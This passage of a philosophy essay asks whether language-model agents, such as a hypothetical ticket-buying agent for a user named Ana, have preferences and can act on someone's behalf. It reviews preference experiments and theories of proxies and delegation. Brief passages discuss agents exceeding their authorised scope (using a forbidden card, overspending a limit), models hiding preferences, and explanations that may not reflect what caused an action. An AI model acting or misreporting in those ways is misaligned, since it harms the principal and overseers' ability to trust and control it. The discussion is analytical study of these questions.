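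This kind of organisation may be too easy to achieve. Suppose we combine three ticket programs, which pursue low prices, short journeys and fewer changes of plane, and let them settle on a compromise. Adding or removing a program changes what the whole pursues, and no single false figure satisfies all three. The result is organised much like the club, but it is hard to believe that it cares about tickets when none of its parts did. A defender of the proposal would agree and say that the parts must themselves care, down to the self-maintaining processes that Deacon describes. But then self-maintenance is what separates systems that care from those that don't, which returns us to the case of the bacterium.

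The comparison with the company also limits what the proposal can show about action. The stereotypical company lacks the kind of goals that, according to the abstract, a genuine mind must have, but it still buys, sells and sues. If List and Pettit are right that companies act, something can act without having desires made up of its parts' desires.

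## What experiments show about preferences in language models

The argument from desire concerns a machine that only maximises a programmed performance measure, such as the fare-sorting program. Ana's language-model agent mostly doesn't fit that description because of how its developers made it.

The model's developers began by training it to predict the next word of existing texts, adjusting it to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "Friday" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.2 it is about 1.6. This penalty has nothing to do with tickets. Much of the model's readiness to follow instructions comes from later training, in which developers reward whole answers. After that training, Ana's instruction makes some continuations, such as a call to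 the flight search, far more probable than others.

Training is normally over by the time Ana uses the agent. The model computes probabilities for the next word, and software picks a word, often partly at random. The prediction penalty and the training reward play no part in this. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) also warns against confusing the reward used in training with a model's own values. Some agents come closer to the sceptic's description. Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* mention agents that add a planning program or a search through possible moves to the language model, and such a search may well maximise a score while it runs.

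Experiments on language models therefore can't refute the premise as it stands, because it is about a different kind of machine. To use the argument against Ana's agent, the sceptic must widen the premise to include language-model agents, saying that they have no desires of their own either. An experiment would count against this wider premise if it found a state in the system that ranks outcomes, keeps the same ranking when the wording changes, and leads the system to bring about what it ranks higher. That state would be a pro-attitude in Davidson's broad sense. Finding a desire in the narrow sense would also require showing that the system feels or cares about the outcome, which the experiments below were not designed to test.

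### Rankings fitted to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders. They repeated the questions to estimate the probability of each choice.

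They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for these probabilities. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the language model, the more accurately one set of utilities predicted its choices in comparisons that the researchers had held back.

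If a model chooses a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle and a bicycle over a parrot, no ranking fits its choices. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

These models don't answer at random, but a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from wanting anything. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would also rank its options consistently.

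Some of the other tests are harder to explain that way. In one, the researchers trained a simple formula to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The utilities may therefore correspond to something inside the model, unlike the 0.6 that we assigned to the planner's ticket. But such a formula can also pick up information that the model never uses. To show that the internal state produces the choices, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the choices change too.

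Another test measured whether models value some things as means to others. In each of 20 scenarios, two starting points led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This resembles the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires of agents, but the models showed it only in their answers to questions.

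Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing action when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. However, this test measured only stated choices. The result would count against the wider premise only if the ranking also guided what a system does when its output has effects, such as which ticket it buys.

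### How much the question matters

According to Mazeika and colleagues, the choices of OpenAI's model GPT-4o implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of the same 11 countries with two answer scales. On a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to lean one way or the other, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

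Khan and colleagues reproduced the unequal treatment of countries and then removed it by adding one option, though their study is not an exact replication because they averaged the ratings instead of fitting utilities. GPT-4o may have had no preference and picked a side only because it had to, as a shopper picks one of two identical cans. Or it may have a preference that it doesn't report, because its training rewarded it for saying that all lives count equally. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. We could learn more by having an agent divide medical supplies between countries, with an equal split as one of its options.

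Other findings by Khan and colleagues are harder to explain as reticence. They put 180 survey questions to five models and varied only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply in words or with a number. On a 0-to-1 scale, this often changed the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries. They also had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking a model to explain itself before rating them had a large effect on some judgements. For letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, the effect size was 0.77, compared with 0.05 for rating each letter separately instead of comparing the two.

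These shifts limit what we can infer from a single questionnaire. If Ana's agent chose the cheapest ticket only when it was listed first, a desire for cheap tickets wouldn't explain its choices well. But the shifts don't prove that models have no preferences, because the format of a question affects people's answers too.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how well the values that models endorse in the abstract match their choices in described situations. Letting models answer the abstract questions neutrally removed weak comparisons, and the remaining answers matched their forced choices in the situations much better. But when models could also answer neutrally in the situations, many of them kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A test of whether models do what they say could therefore give opposite results depending on where it allows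 neutral answers. Still, the better match with forced choices is some evidence that models have real preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all these experiments, the models chose between descriptions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from ten providers start work on whatever they chose. The researchers object to calling a choice in an imaginary case, such as one about a runaway trolley, a "revealed" preference, because the choice has no consequences.

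In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 80 or 160 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like this one, and others were creative, like inventing funny meanings for acronyms. At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. If they had only been trying to write less, they would have shortened the creative tasks just as often. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine that always reason before answering, it correlated at 0.83 with their score on a general index of ability. Among nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58 and could more easily have been due to chance.

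In another experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose one from each pair to answer. The models tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts, and to avoid those that involved recommending products, making ethical judgements or giving an unwelcome honest answer. A model would typically choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97% of the time. When the choice was between work tasks from different industries, professional and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, though the rankings varied more between models than they had for questions.

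Nearly every model's favourite questions were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To write these, the researchers let models produce whatever they liked, then worked out what questions would elicit similar texts. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays on themes such as memory and attention. Because the questions were built from texts that models readily produce, the preference for them might show only what kind of text is easiest to draw out of a model, so "leisure" may be the wrong word for what explains it.

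Wang and colleagues also confirmed that more capable models less often make cyclic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This result depends partly on whether one includes models that strongly favour whichever option is in a certain position. Without those models, the correlation between ability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions, and for work tasks it was only −0.25, which is well within the range of chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include them because their choices are still inconsistent, even if position bias is the cause. That is true, but part of the trend is then a decline in position bias among more capable models, which is not the same as starting to want something.

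They compare their method to experiments in which people have a reason to choose honestly because they will get what they choose. The comparison is inexact because converting 160 temperatures takes a person time and patience, whereas the sceptic disputes that it is any burden to a model, and the experiment can't assume that it is. The experiment does show that models have stable tendencies to take on some tasks and leave others. On the theory that a desire is a disposition to act on one's beliefs, such a tendency is a desire if the model also has beliefs about what each task involves.

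A desire normally affects how hard someone works as well as what they choose. If Ana wants to get home and hard work would get her there, she will tend to work harder. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment on whether language models do the same. The quality of their output changed when researchers urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or included signs that a task was harmful, but not when good work would have brought about outcomes that matched the models' stated preferences.

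This is the most direct evidence against reading desires into forced choices. Exhortation affected the quality of the models' work, so they had not already been doing all they could. But they may not have believed that a better answer would bring about the outcome, and a person who doubted it would not have tried harder either. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader cites another 2026 paper, in which models' reports of their own motivation matched their choices. One of the researchers replies that their own work concerns only preferences found by offering pairs of outcomes. Both findings could be right, because a model could tend to choose certain tasks without tending to strive for certain outcomes.

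Developers also reported in 2026 that some of their agents had done things outside their authorised scope. Such reports show that instructions alone don't determine an agent's behaviour, but they don't show whether the agent had a desire. Suppose Ana tells her agent not to use her business credit card, and it uses the card anyway. Her instruction might have dropped out of the text the model was continuing, or the model might have misread it. Or training might have given the agent a strong tendency to complete purchases, which on some theories is a desire. To find out, we could repeat the instruction and give the agent another card that works. If it stopped using the business card, we would have no reason to say that it wanted to use that one. If it found ways to use the business card whatever we did, it would be much more tempting to say that it wanted to.

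### Real preferences or role play

Even if a model consistently acts on a ranking, the ranking might belong to a character it is playing. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, asks whether we could ever sensibly call agents built from language models conscious, given that they are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour and we can see what they do as "merely" role play. We can ask the same about their preferences. A model learns from text in which people say what they want, and later training steers it towards the character of a helpful assistant. When Ana's agent writes that it would rather avoid a night at the airport, it may be writing what suits that character.

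Some results are what we would expect on this reading. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values money less the later it arrives, and that the decline follows much the same curve as it tends to in people. They also found that more capable models have more similar rankings, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much the same texts.

Wang and colleagues argue that role play doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because a model playing a helpful assistant should not try to avoid tedious work. This argument is not very convincing. Human writing includes many assistants who find their work tedious, and a model that imitates them might imitate their boredom too. Testing the same models before their later training would help, but Wang and colleagues did not have access to those earlier versions.

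It is also unclear how much it would matter if the model were only playing a role. An agent that plays the part of someone buying a ticket really does spend Ana's money, whereas an actor who plays a thief doesn't steal anything. The actor also has other desires, such as wanting to be paid. If the model has none, only the character's goals guide the system. Those goals may be fragile, however. If a stranger told Ana that she wanted to stay at the airport, she would still want to get home, but a sentence like that might be enough to change what her agent pursues.

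Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, as Sorbonne Université's slides explain it, that a thing has no mental states if everything it does is explained through somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour. This condition excludes puppets and characters in novels, because we explain what they do by what the puppeteer or novelist wants them to do. If a language model deliberately made its character act in certain ways, the character would fail the test, but the model itself would then have beliefs and desires. If the model has no beliefs and desires about the character's behaviour, the character passes. Passing isn't enough to have a mind, so a sceptic can still say that there are no beliefs or desires anywhere in the system. According to the slides, the condition also excludes companies, so anyone who accepts it must reject List and Pettit's view that a company has attitudes of its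 own.

Interpretationists, who hold that a system has desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, are more willing to take the preferences as real. On their view, preferences that began as imitation can still count if they now explain what the system does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, point out that people give language agents their goals in ordinary language and that the agents store them in a form people can read. If Ana's agent keeps a note saying "find the cheapest fare" and then searches six sites, we hardly need an experiment to tell what it is trying to do. Experiments matter more for preferences that nobody wrote down, such as the one against tedious work. An interpretationist should take these seriously to the extent that they predict behaviour in new settings. The preferences between countries did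 not do so once GPT-4o could stay neutral.

On a different view, a model is more like a library than a librarian. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the claim that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from the human writing it learned from. If so, a model that writes "I prefer the morning flight" need not be expressing a preference of its own, just as a library isn't expressing one when the sentence appears in one of its books. They think, however, that the comparison faces a separate difficulty, which they call the novel reference problem. The comparison also seems to cast more doubt on evidence from what models say they prefer than on evidence from which tasks they take on, because a library doesn't choose between tasks.

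In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assess whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining both their internal representations and their dispositions to act. No single experiment covers both well. Mazeika and colleagues looked inside the models but relied on their answers, while Wang and colleagues observed which tasks models took on without examining their internals.

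Another question is what would have the preferences. One language model can run Ana's agent and, at the same time, an agent for the airline that is trying to get the highest price out of her. If the desires belonged to the model, it would want the fare to be both low and high. It seems better to attribute each desire to one run of the model, or to the character it adopts in that run. According to an abstract on Butlin's PhilPeople page, the strongest views on this problem identify the mind with a single virtual instance, with a persona in such an instance, or with a persona of the model. A preference that shows up in every conversation, such as the one against tedium, might belong to a persona of the model even if Ana's goal does not.

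### Butlin on language agents

Butlin denied in 2022 that models trained only on prediction are agents, and later discussed systems like Ana's in *The agency in language agents*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that these systems are agents, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. The worry is that a system that relies on predictions of what text would come next is not pursuing anything.

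According to slides from Sorbonne Université, his answer is that it depends on whether the system can learn to produce outputs that serve its goals over several steps. A chatbot trained only on prediction is a borderline case. A chatbot also trained with rewards qualifies, with the reservation that its training rewards single replies, not whole conversations. The characters in the simulated town qualify because they have memories, explicit goals and a way of learning from experience. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve. Ana's agent would have a good claim to qualify if it noted which sellers' payment pages had failed and avoided them on her next trip.

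But Butlin doubts that such agents have desires. He takes Quinn's man, who turns on radios without seeing any good in it, to show that representing a goal and acting on it is not enough for desire. On the slides' account, he adds two conditions:

- *Practical reasoning.* The process that selects actions must be one that succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the system's objectives. Prediction training sets a different standard, and nobody yet knows whether language models have also learned to reason in this way.
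- *Coherent acquisition.* The system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. People do this partly through frustration, which gives them a reason to change desires that conflict. The characters in the simulated town fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but not on what they are aiming at.

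Ana's agent would also fail the second condition, at least for the goal of finding a cheap ticket. She typed that goal in, and the agent can't drop it when it conflicts with something else it wants. The tendencies the model acquired in training are a harder case, because reward training does shape many of them together. Capable models also have few preference cycles, as we would expect if something had made their preferences fit together, but we can't tell from this what did.

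The second condition may not be necessary for desire. If a surgeon gave someone a new desire overnight, as happened to Omar with his stamps, most of us would say that the person had it by morning. The slides also raise the question of whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. He has defended a demanding notion of desire before. In another abstract on PhilPeople, he distinguishes desires from basic drives and concludes that hunger is not a desire.

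If Butlin is right, some language agents act without having desires. This supports the sceptic's claim that the machine has no desires of its own, but it contradicts the claim that anything that acts has desires. The sceptic could restore the second claim by reading "desire" broadly, but a goal that an agent represents and acts on is a strong candidate for a desire in that sense.

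## What it is to act on behalf of another

Even if Ana's language-model agent acts, it does not follow that it acts *for her*. According to the argument from loyalty, the agent acts but not for her, because whoever acts for a principal accepts a role and puts the principal's interests first, and a machine can do neither. Whether that is true depends on what it means to act "for" someone.

### Sake, interest and behalf

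Edlich and Vandieken start with two cases in which Sally drops her pencil while working. In the first, John picks it up because he is kind and cares about her. In the second, Chris picks it up because he is about to ask her for a favour and wants her in a good mood. Both men act in Sally's interest, since she gets her pencil back, but only John acts for her sake, because acting for someone's sake depends on the motive.

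Neither of them acts on Sally's behalf. Anyone may pick up a pencil, and neither man needed a right or power of Sally's to do it. But someone who casts Sally's vote at a shareholders' meeting can do so only because she has a vote. He may find her tiresome and vote in a way that loses her money, but he still votes on her behalf.

Edlich and Vandieken call this feature *normative other-directedness*. An action has it if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

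- The claims, duties or normative powers on which the agent acts derive from another person's claims, duties or powers.
- Acting on them is part of what makes it that action.

A normative power is the ability to change what people owe one another, for example by signing a contract. Casting Sally's vote meets the second condition because no act would count as casting her vote if she had no vote.

A program that cares about nothing can't buy a ticket for Ana's sake. The purchase can still be in her interest, as rain is in a farmer's. Whether the program buys the ticket on her behalf depends on whether it uses a power that belongs to her. Most of its work doesn't require one, since anyone may look up fares. Edlich and Vandieken make a similar point about lawyers, who help their clients in some ways that don't involve representing them, such as finding information. But paying uses Ana's power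 to commit herself, because once the order goes through, the airline owes her a seat and she owes the fare. So if the program acts on her behalf at all, it does so when it pays, in the last few seconds of its work.

One way to act on someone's behalf is to represent her. Edlich and Vandieken explain this as *normative replacement*. Within some domain, the representative takes over some of her claims, duties and powers, and while the arrangement lasts, only he can act on them. She remains their primary holder, and his standing derives from hers. On this account, if you authorise a lawyer to negotiate for you, you can't negotiate for yourself until you withdraw the lawyer's authority.

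Read strictly, the definition excludes Ana's program, because she can still book a ticket herself while it searches. But it would also exclude many human agents, since an owner who gives a friend the power to sell her car can usually still sell it herself. Edlich and Vandieken accept in a footnote that a client may keep some power over what she has delegated, so it seems best to treat full replacement as typical of representation but not essential to it.

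The other way to act on someone's behalf is to support her claims without taking her place. In one of their examples, Anna and her neighbour Bert are arguing about whether she may leave her shoes in the hallway. Caterine, who lives on the same floor, joins in on Anna's side. Anna can go on arguing, and Bert now has two opponents. In another, Kyle confronts a man who has made a racist remark to Sarah on the metro, although Kyle can see that she would rather ignore it. Nobody authorised him and he accepted no role, but he still speaks on Sarah's behalf.

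Kyle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that acting for another always involves accepting a role. But his case does little to show that a machine can act for another. Edlich and Vandieken think he has standing to object because he is a member of the moral community, whose members may normally make demands on one another's behalf. Ana's program might write to demand a refund that the airline owes her, but few people would regard the program as a member of the community who has taken her side, so to act on her behalf it would have to represent her.

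Representation requires authority, which Ana can give, but less loyalty than the argument assumes. Suppose a lawyer has authority to sign a contract for her client and signs it when she plainly shouldn't. Edlich and Vandieken say that she is to blame but the contract stands. If she had signed something outside her authority, her signature would have had no effect. So the program's indifference to Ana doesn't by itself prevent it from acting on her behalf.

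### Using a power that belongs to someone else

Edlich and Vandieken's definition may pose another obstacle, because it requires the program to act on claims, duties or powers. Something that can't owe or be owed anything may be unable to have claims, duties or powers, even derived ones.

Duties are the hardest thing for a machine to take over. When a spokesperson takes over a company's duty to answer questions, journalists can blame her if she doesn't turn up. Suppose Ana promises to send her mother a flight number and tells a program to do it, but the program crashes. Ana may have broken her promise or may have a good excuse, but the program hasn't failed in any duty, because the duty was still Ana's and she was using the program to carry it out.

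Claims are an easier case, because one can press a claim for somebody without having a claim of the same kind oneself. A lawyer who demands her client's unpaid rent, for example, is not claiming that the tenant owes *her* the rent. The program can certainly send a letter that asks for a refund, though one can still question whether sending it amounts to making a demand.

Powers matter most in the ticket example. Suppose a mother sends her six-year-old to the corner shop to put a pint of milk on the family's account. The child can't take on a debt of her own, but when she asks for the milk, her mother owes the shopkeeper for it. So a person can use someone else's power to take on a debt without having such a power themselves.

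But an event can change what people owe without being an exercise of a power. Suppose Ana and her brother agree that she will pay for lunch if it rains. When it rains, she owes him lunch because she used her own power to bind herself when she made the agreement, and the rain only met its condition. A sceptic can describe the ticket program in the same way. When Ana entered her card details and set a price limit, she agreed to pay for whichever ticket the program selected, and its output only determines which ticket that is.

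The child differs from the rain because she knows she is getting milk for her mother and means to do so. If using a power requires an intention like hers, the program's inability to owe anything matters less than whether it has intentions and which intentions are needed to act for a principal.

### What a proxy has to intend

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's act can count as another person or group doing something. In his simplest case, a group's members agree on a message and appoint a spokesperson to deliver it. Their audience accepts the arrangement and can recognise when she is speaking as their spokesperson. When she delivers the message, her words count as the group's announcement. If nobody had authorised her, the same words would not have committed the group to anything.

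Her words have what Ludwig, following the philosopher John Searle, calls a *status function*, which is a function that something can serve only because the parties to a transaction accept that it is to do so. Twenty-dollar bills and royal seals have status functions. A *status role* is a status function that belongs to an agent, who normally fulfils it by intentionally exercising her agency in the role. Ludwig's proxies must themselves accept that they have the role. Prisoners of war, by contrast, have a status whose rules their captors enforce by threats, without expecting the prisoners to agree to them.

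The proxy therefore needs to accept the role and act intentionally in it, but the principal doesn't have to intend every detail. If Ludwig gives someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying whatever shares she buys. He intentionally invests through her but doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, Ana can intend to buy a cheap ticket without intending to buy the one with a change in Lisbon.

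Ludwig also requires that the person represented authorise the proxy. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's money, the guardian acts for the child but is not her proxy, because the child didn't authorise anyone. We don't say that the child buys and sells, as we would if she had hired a broker. So it is possible to act for someone without being her proxy. This doesn't help show that a program can act for its principal, because the guardian is an actor and the program, though authorised, may not be.

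In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) divides a proxy action into two intentional events. First the principal authorises the proxy, which transfers to him her normative capacity to perform a certain intentional action. Then the proxy uses that capacity. The principal can transfer only a capacity she has, so someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it, and nobody can authorise a killing. The proxy must also agree to take on the role. His reason for acting is then to comply with the authorisation, whatever the principal's own reasons may be.

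Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy must do what they agreed to do, even if it turns out badly for the principal, and doesn't have to act in the principal's best interest. So he rejects the loyalty argument's claim that an agent must put the principal first, but keeps its claim that an agent must accept a role.

He also distinguishes acting *through* someone from acting *by means of* something. You can show a visitor where you live by means of a map, whereas you sell your house through an estate agent, who makes decisions of her own. On his view, dogs are not proxies. An owner may have to pay for the damage her dog does, but she can't authorise it to do anything for her. This suggests that being able to act intentionally is not enough to be a proxy. A dog plausibly acts intentionally when it fetches the newspaper, but it can't agree to a role with limits and answer for exceeding them.

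Ana's language-model agent comes closer than a dog to accepting a role. It may reply that it will book her ticket, and it may refuse to use a card that appears to be stolen. But the consequences of having a role are hard to apply to it. According to Garcia-Godinez, if a spokesperson exceeds her authority, the announcement is hers, not the company's, and she may have to compensate the company for the damage. Suppose Ana sets a limit of 300 and the agent pays 450. She could ask a human travel agent to cover the difference, but the program has no money. If we call the purchase its own, Ana can turn only to the people who built or sold it.

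Garcia-Godinez also holds that proxies must be able to answer for what they did by giving reasons that explain or justify it. Ana can ask the program why it paid 450, and it will probably produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation might not describe what led to the purchase. People sometimes give false explanations too, but they can still apologise, make amends and lose the client's trust. The program probably does not take on this kind of accountability when it writes "I'll book that for you".

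None of these doubts is about desire. According to the argument from loyalty, only something with interests or desires can accept a role. But a travel company can accept one by signing a contract, though it feels nothing, and so could Chalmers's Vulcan, who has goals but feels no pleasure or displeasure. These examples suggest that accepting a role depends on being able to bind oneself and answer for the result. A sceptic would therefore have a better argument if they denied that a machine can do this than if they relied on its lack of desire. The examples don't show that something with no desires in any sense could accept a role, since the company and the Vulcan both have aims.

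### Computers as surrogates

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, are more optimistic about comparing computers with human agents. They observe that debates about whether computers could be moral agents usually assume an agent who pursues her own desires within moral limits. But stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers act within a role and pursue the desires and interests of their clients. Johnson and Powers call this *surrogate agency* and argue that it is a good model for the morality of computer agents. On this model, a computer's lack of its own desires is less of a problem, because surrogates are not supposed to pursue their own desires.

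They point to three likenesses between human surrogates and computer agents:

- Both work towards an outcome that the client or user wants.
- Both receive information from that person.
- Both operate under constraints that people expect them to respect.

Johnson and Powers mention liability as one difference between human surrogates and computer agents. A client can sue a human surrogate who falls below a certain standard of diligence or authority. They take this to suggest that people should develop such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before putting the agents into operation.

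The other difference is that human surrogates often have a responsibility to gather information and keep it up to date, whereas the adequacy of a computer's information seems to depend on its program and its user. Current systems have narrowed this gap. Ana's agent, for example, looks up fares, seat availability and luggage rules. But an agent can look something up without being responsible for doing so. If it relies on last year's visa rules and the airline turns Ana away, she might accuse the developers of negligence, but it would be odd to accuse the agent.

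The three likenesses do not show that a computer acts on its user's behalf, because a thermostat shares them. It works towards the temperature that the householder wants, receives that temperature from her and operates within limits. Johnson and Powers also say that a human surrogate has a personal interest in fulfilling her role. The closest thing in Ana's agent is its trained tendency to follow instructions, which a thermostat lacks.

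In *Computer systems*, which she wrote alone, Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents in the traditional sense. She accepts that their behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions, but argues that they fail the remaining one because they have no mental states. Even if we credited them with some, she adds, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. Her co-author Powers later argued that a computer could in principle have reasons of its own. We can accept the surrogate model without settling this disagreement, because the model is useful for deciding what to require of these systems. For example, Johnson and Powers ask whether a program can "know" when it is appropriate to give away information about its client. If a seller offers a discount in exchange for Ana's contact list, her agent should refuse, whether or not it literally knows anything.

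### Delegating and adopting a goal

Computer scientists have also studied what it means to act for somebody. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) points out that one important notion of an agent relies on the idea of doing a task on someone's behalf, and argues that this notion needs a theory of delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi develop such a theory in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. In their sense, Ana delegates whenever she needs or likes another agent's action and makes it part of her own plan.

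*Weak* delegation involves no agreement or request. Suppose Ana's neighbour always clears the shared path when it snows. She wants it clear, believes that he can and will clear it in time, prefers to leave it to him, and so decides not to do it herself. He need not know that she relies on him. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that delegation at this basic level can involve a non-cognitive agent, so Ana can delegate weakly to the fare-sorting program.

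*Strict* delegation is a kind of contract. The agent that takes on the task knows that the principal is relying on it and accepts. It believes it can achieve the result, intends to do so for the principal, and is committed to her. These conditions are close to what Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez require of a proxy, and it is just as doubtful that the program meets them.

How much Ana leaves open is a separate matter. "Buy seat 14C on the 9.10" specifies the whole task, and Falcone and Castelfranchi call this closed delegation. "Get me home by Friday" is open, because it specifies a result and leaves the plan to the agent. People often delegate openly because they lack the local and up-to-date knowledge to specify a plan. The agent can then help them at several levels, for which Ana's program might provide these examples:

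- *Literal help*: it buys exactly the ticket she asked for.
- *Overhelp*: it buys the ticket and also checks her in.
- *Critical help*: it gets her the same seat from a different seller, because the one she named has closed for the night.
- *Critical overhelp*: it changes the seller and also checks her in.
- *Hypercritical help*: it doesn't buy the ticket, because her passport will have expired by Friday, and starts on the renewal form instead.

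The deeper levels can cause conflict even when the agent is trying to help. If the program moves Ana to a better connection, she may miss the friend she had arranged to meet at the original stopover. She may also disagree about whether a change would have the promised result, or think that the program had no right to make it. Deeper help requires more intelligence but not more commitment. A program could provide hypercritical help without having agreed to anything, and a clerk who does only what Ana tells him may be fully committed to her.

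Falcone and Castelfranchi call the other side of the relationship *adoption*. One agent adopts another's goal if it has the goal because, and for as long as, the other has it. The second part is demanding. Suppose Ana's mother buys her a ticket as a surprise. A clerk who hears about it will stop looking, even if nobody has cancelled the order, because Ana no longer needs a ticket. The fare-sorting program will buy a second ticket, because its goal came from Ana but no longer depends on hers. Her language-model agent might do better if it can read her email and finds the confirmation there. If it reliably stopped in cases like this, its goal would follow Ana's as adoption requires.

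One might object that a system must already have goals to adopt another. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* treats self-interested goal adoption as one guarantee of an agent's control over its own goals. On the natural reading, such an agent adopts someone else's goal only when doing so serves a goal it already has. A system with no goals would have no such reason to accept or reject Ana's goal. She would set the system's goal as she sets an alarm clock, and it would be misleading to say that the system adopted hers.

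This is a good description of the fare-sorting program. It fits the language-model agent less well, because in training that agent acquired a readiness to carry out requests. Real adoption may not require a further goal that the readiness serves, though the sceptic could insist that it does. A small child who picks up something a stranger has dropped, for example, may have no further goal in helping.

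### From a megaphone to a lawyer

The table lists six things and people that Ana might use or engage, and shows which features change from one case to the next. The order isn't a simple scale, because some features disappear and come back.

| Ana uses or engages | What changes from the previous case |
|---|---|
| A megaphone | This is the starting point: it only makes her own words louder |
| A signature stamp | Other people accept its mark as hers, so using it can change what she owes |
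| A messenger who can't read the letter he carries | Somebody else agrees to perform a step, performs it intentionally and could refuse |
| The ticket program | Something other than Ana selects what she will owe, but it is doubtful that anything agrees or intends |
| A spokesperson with a fixed text | Agreement and intention return, and she understands the message but doesn't choose it |
| A lawyer with power to negotiate | She also chooses terms that will bind Ana, and may disagree with her about them |

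When Ana stamps a contract, she is the one who signs it. The stamp, like Ludwig's royal seal, has a status function but no status role, because its function doesn't require it to exercise agency.

Suppose the messenger carries a letter in which Ana accepts an offer for her flat, and he has no idea that there is an offer. He intentionally delivers the letter, but he doesn't intentionally accept the offer. As Davidson pointed out, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The messenger can be Ana's proxy for delivering the letter while being only a means by which she accepts the offer. Whether somebody, or something, is an agent or a tool may therefore depend on which action we are asking about.

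Ludwig notes a similar division in how we talk about proxies. When a man with power of attorney signs for him at the sale of his house, that man signs the documents, but Ludwig sells the house. With the stamp, Ana would do both. It seems natural to say that the program filled in the form and Ana bought the ticket, which makes the program sound more like the man with power of attorney than like the stamp. But this is weak evidence that the program acts, because we also say that a dishwasher washed the plates without inferring that dishwashers act.

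The program's ability to select a ticket doesn't prove much by itself either. If Ana rolls a die to choose between six flights, the die settles which ticket she buys, but she is still the only buyer. The fare-sorting program is more useful than a die because its selection depends on price. The language-model agent can also take account of things Ana mentioned in passing, such as her dislike of early mornings. A lawyer exercises this kind of discretion when she has to work out what would serve her client in situations her instructions don't cover. In this respect, the language-model agent resembles the lawyer more than the spokesperson does.

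SciPod's *Being on Someone's Side* summarises a different view, held by the philosopher Neil Roughley, that to act on others' behalf, a person must do something in a way that is meant to count as standing for them. Someone who cleans a shared kitchen may therefore benefit the others without acting on their behalf. This leaves open who has to mean it. If it is enough that Ana and the airline treat the order as hers, the program qualifies, but so does the stamp. If the one who acts has to mean it, the lawyer qualifies and the stamp doesn't, and the program qualifies only if it intends its order to count as Ana's.

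"Ana bought the ticket by means of the program" is an accurate and complete description of the fare-sorting case. She wanted the cheapest fare, and the program applied a rule for finding it. The sentence is also true of the language-model agent, but it may be incomplete, because the agent may also have acted. A blind man crosses the road by means of a guide dog, yet the dog acts when it refuses to step off the kerb because a car is coming, even though he has told it to go forward. So something can act even when a person does something by means of it. If Ana's agent acts, it is like the dog in this respect, but it also completed a transaction that created a debt for her.

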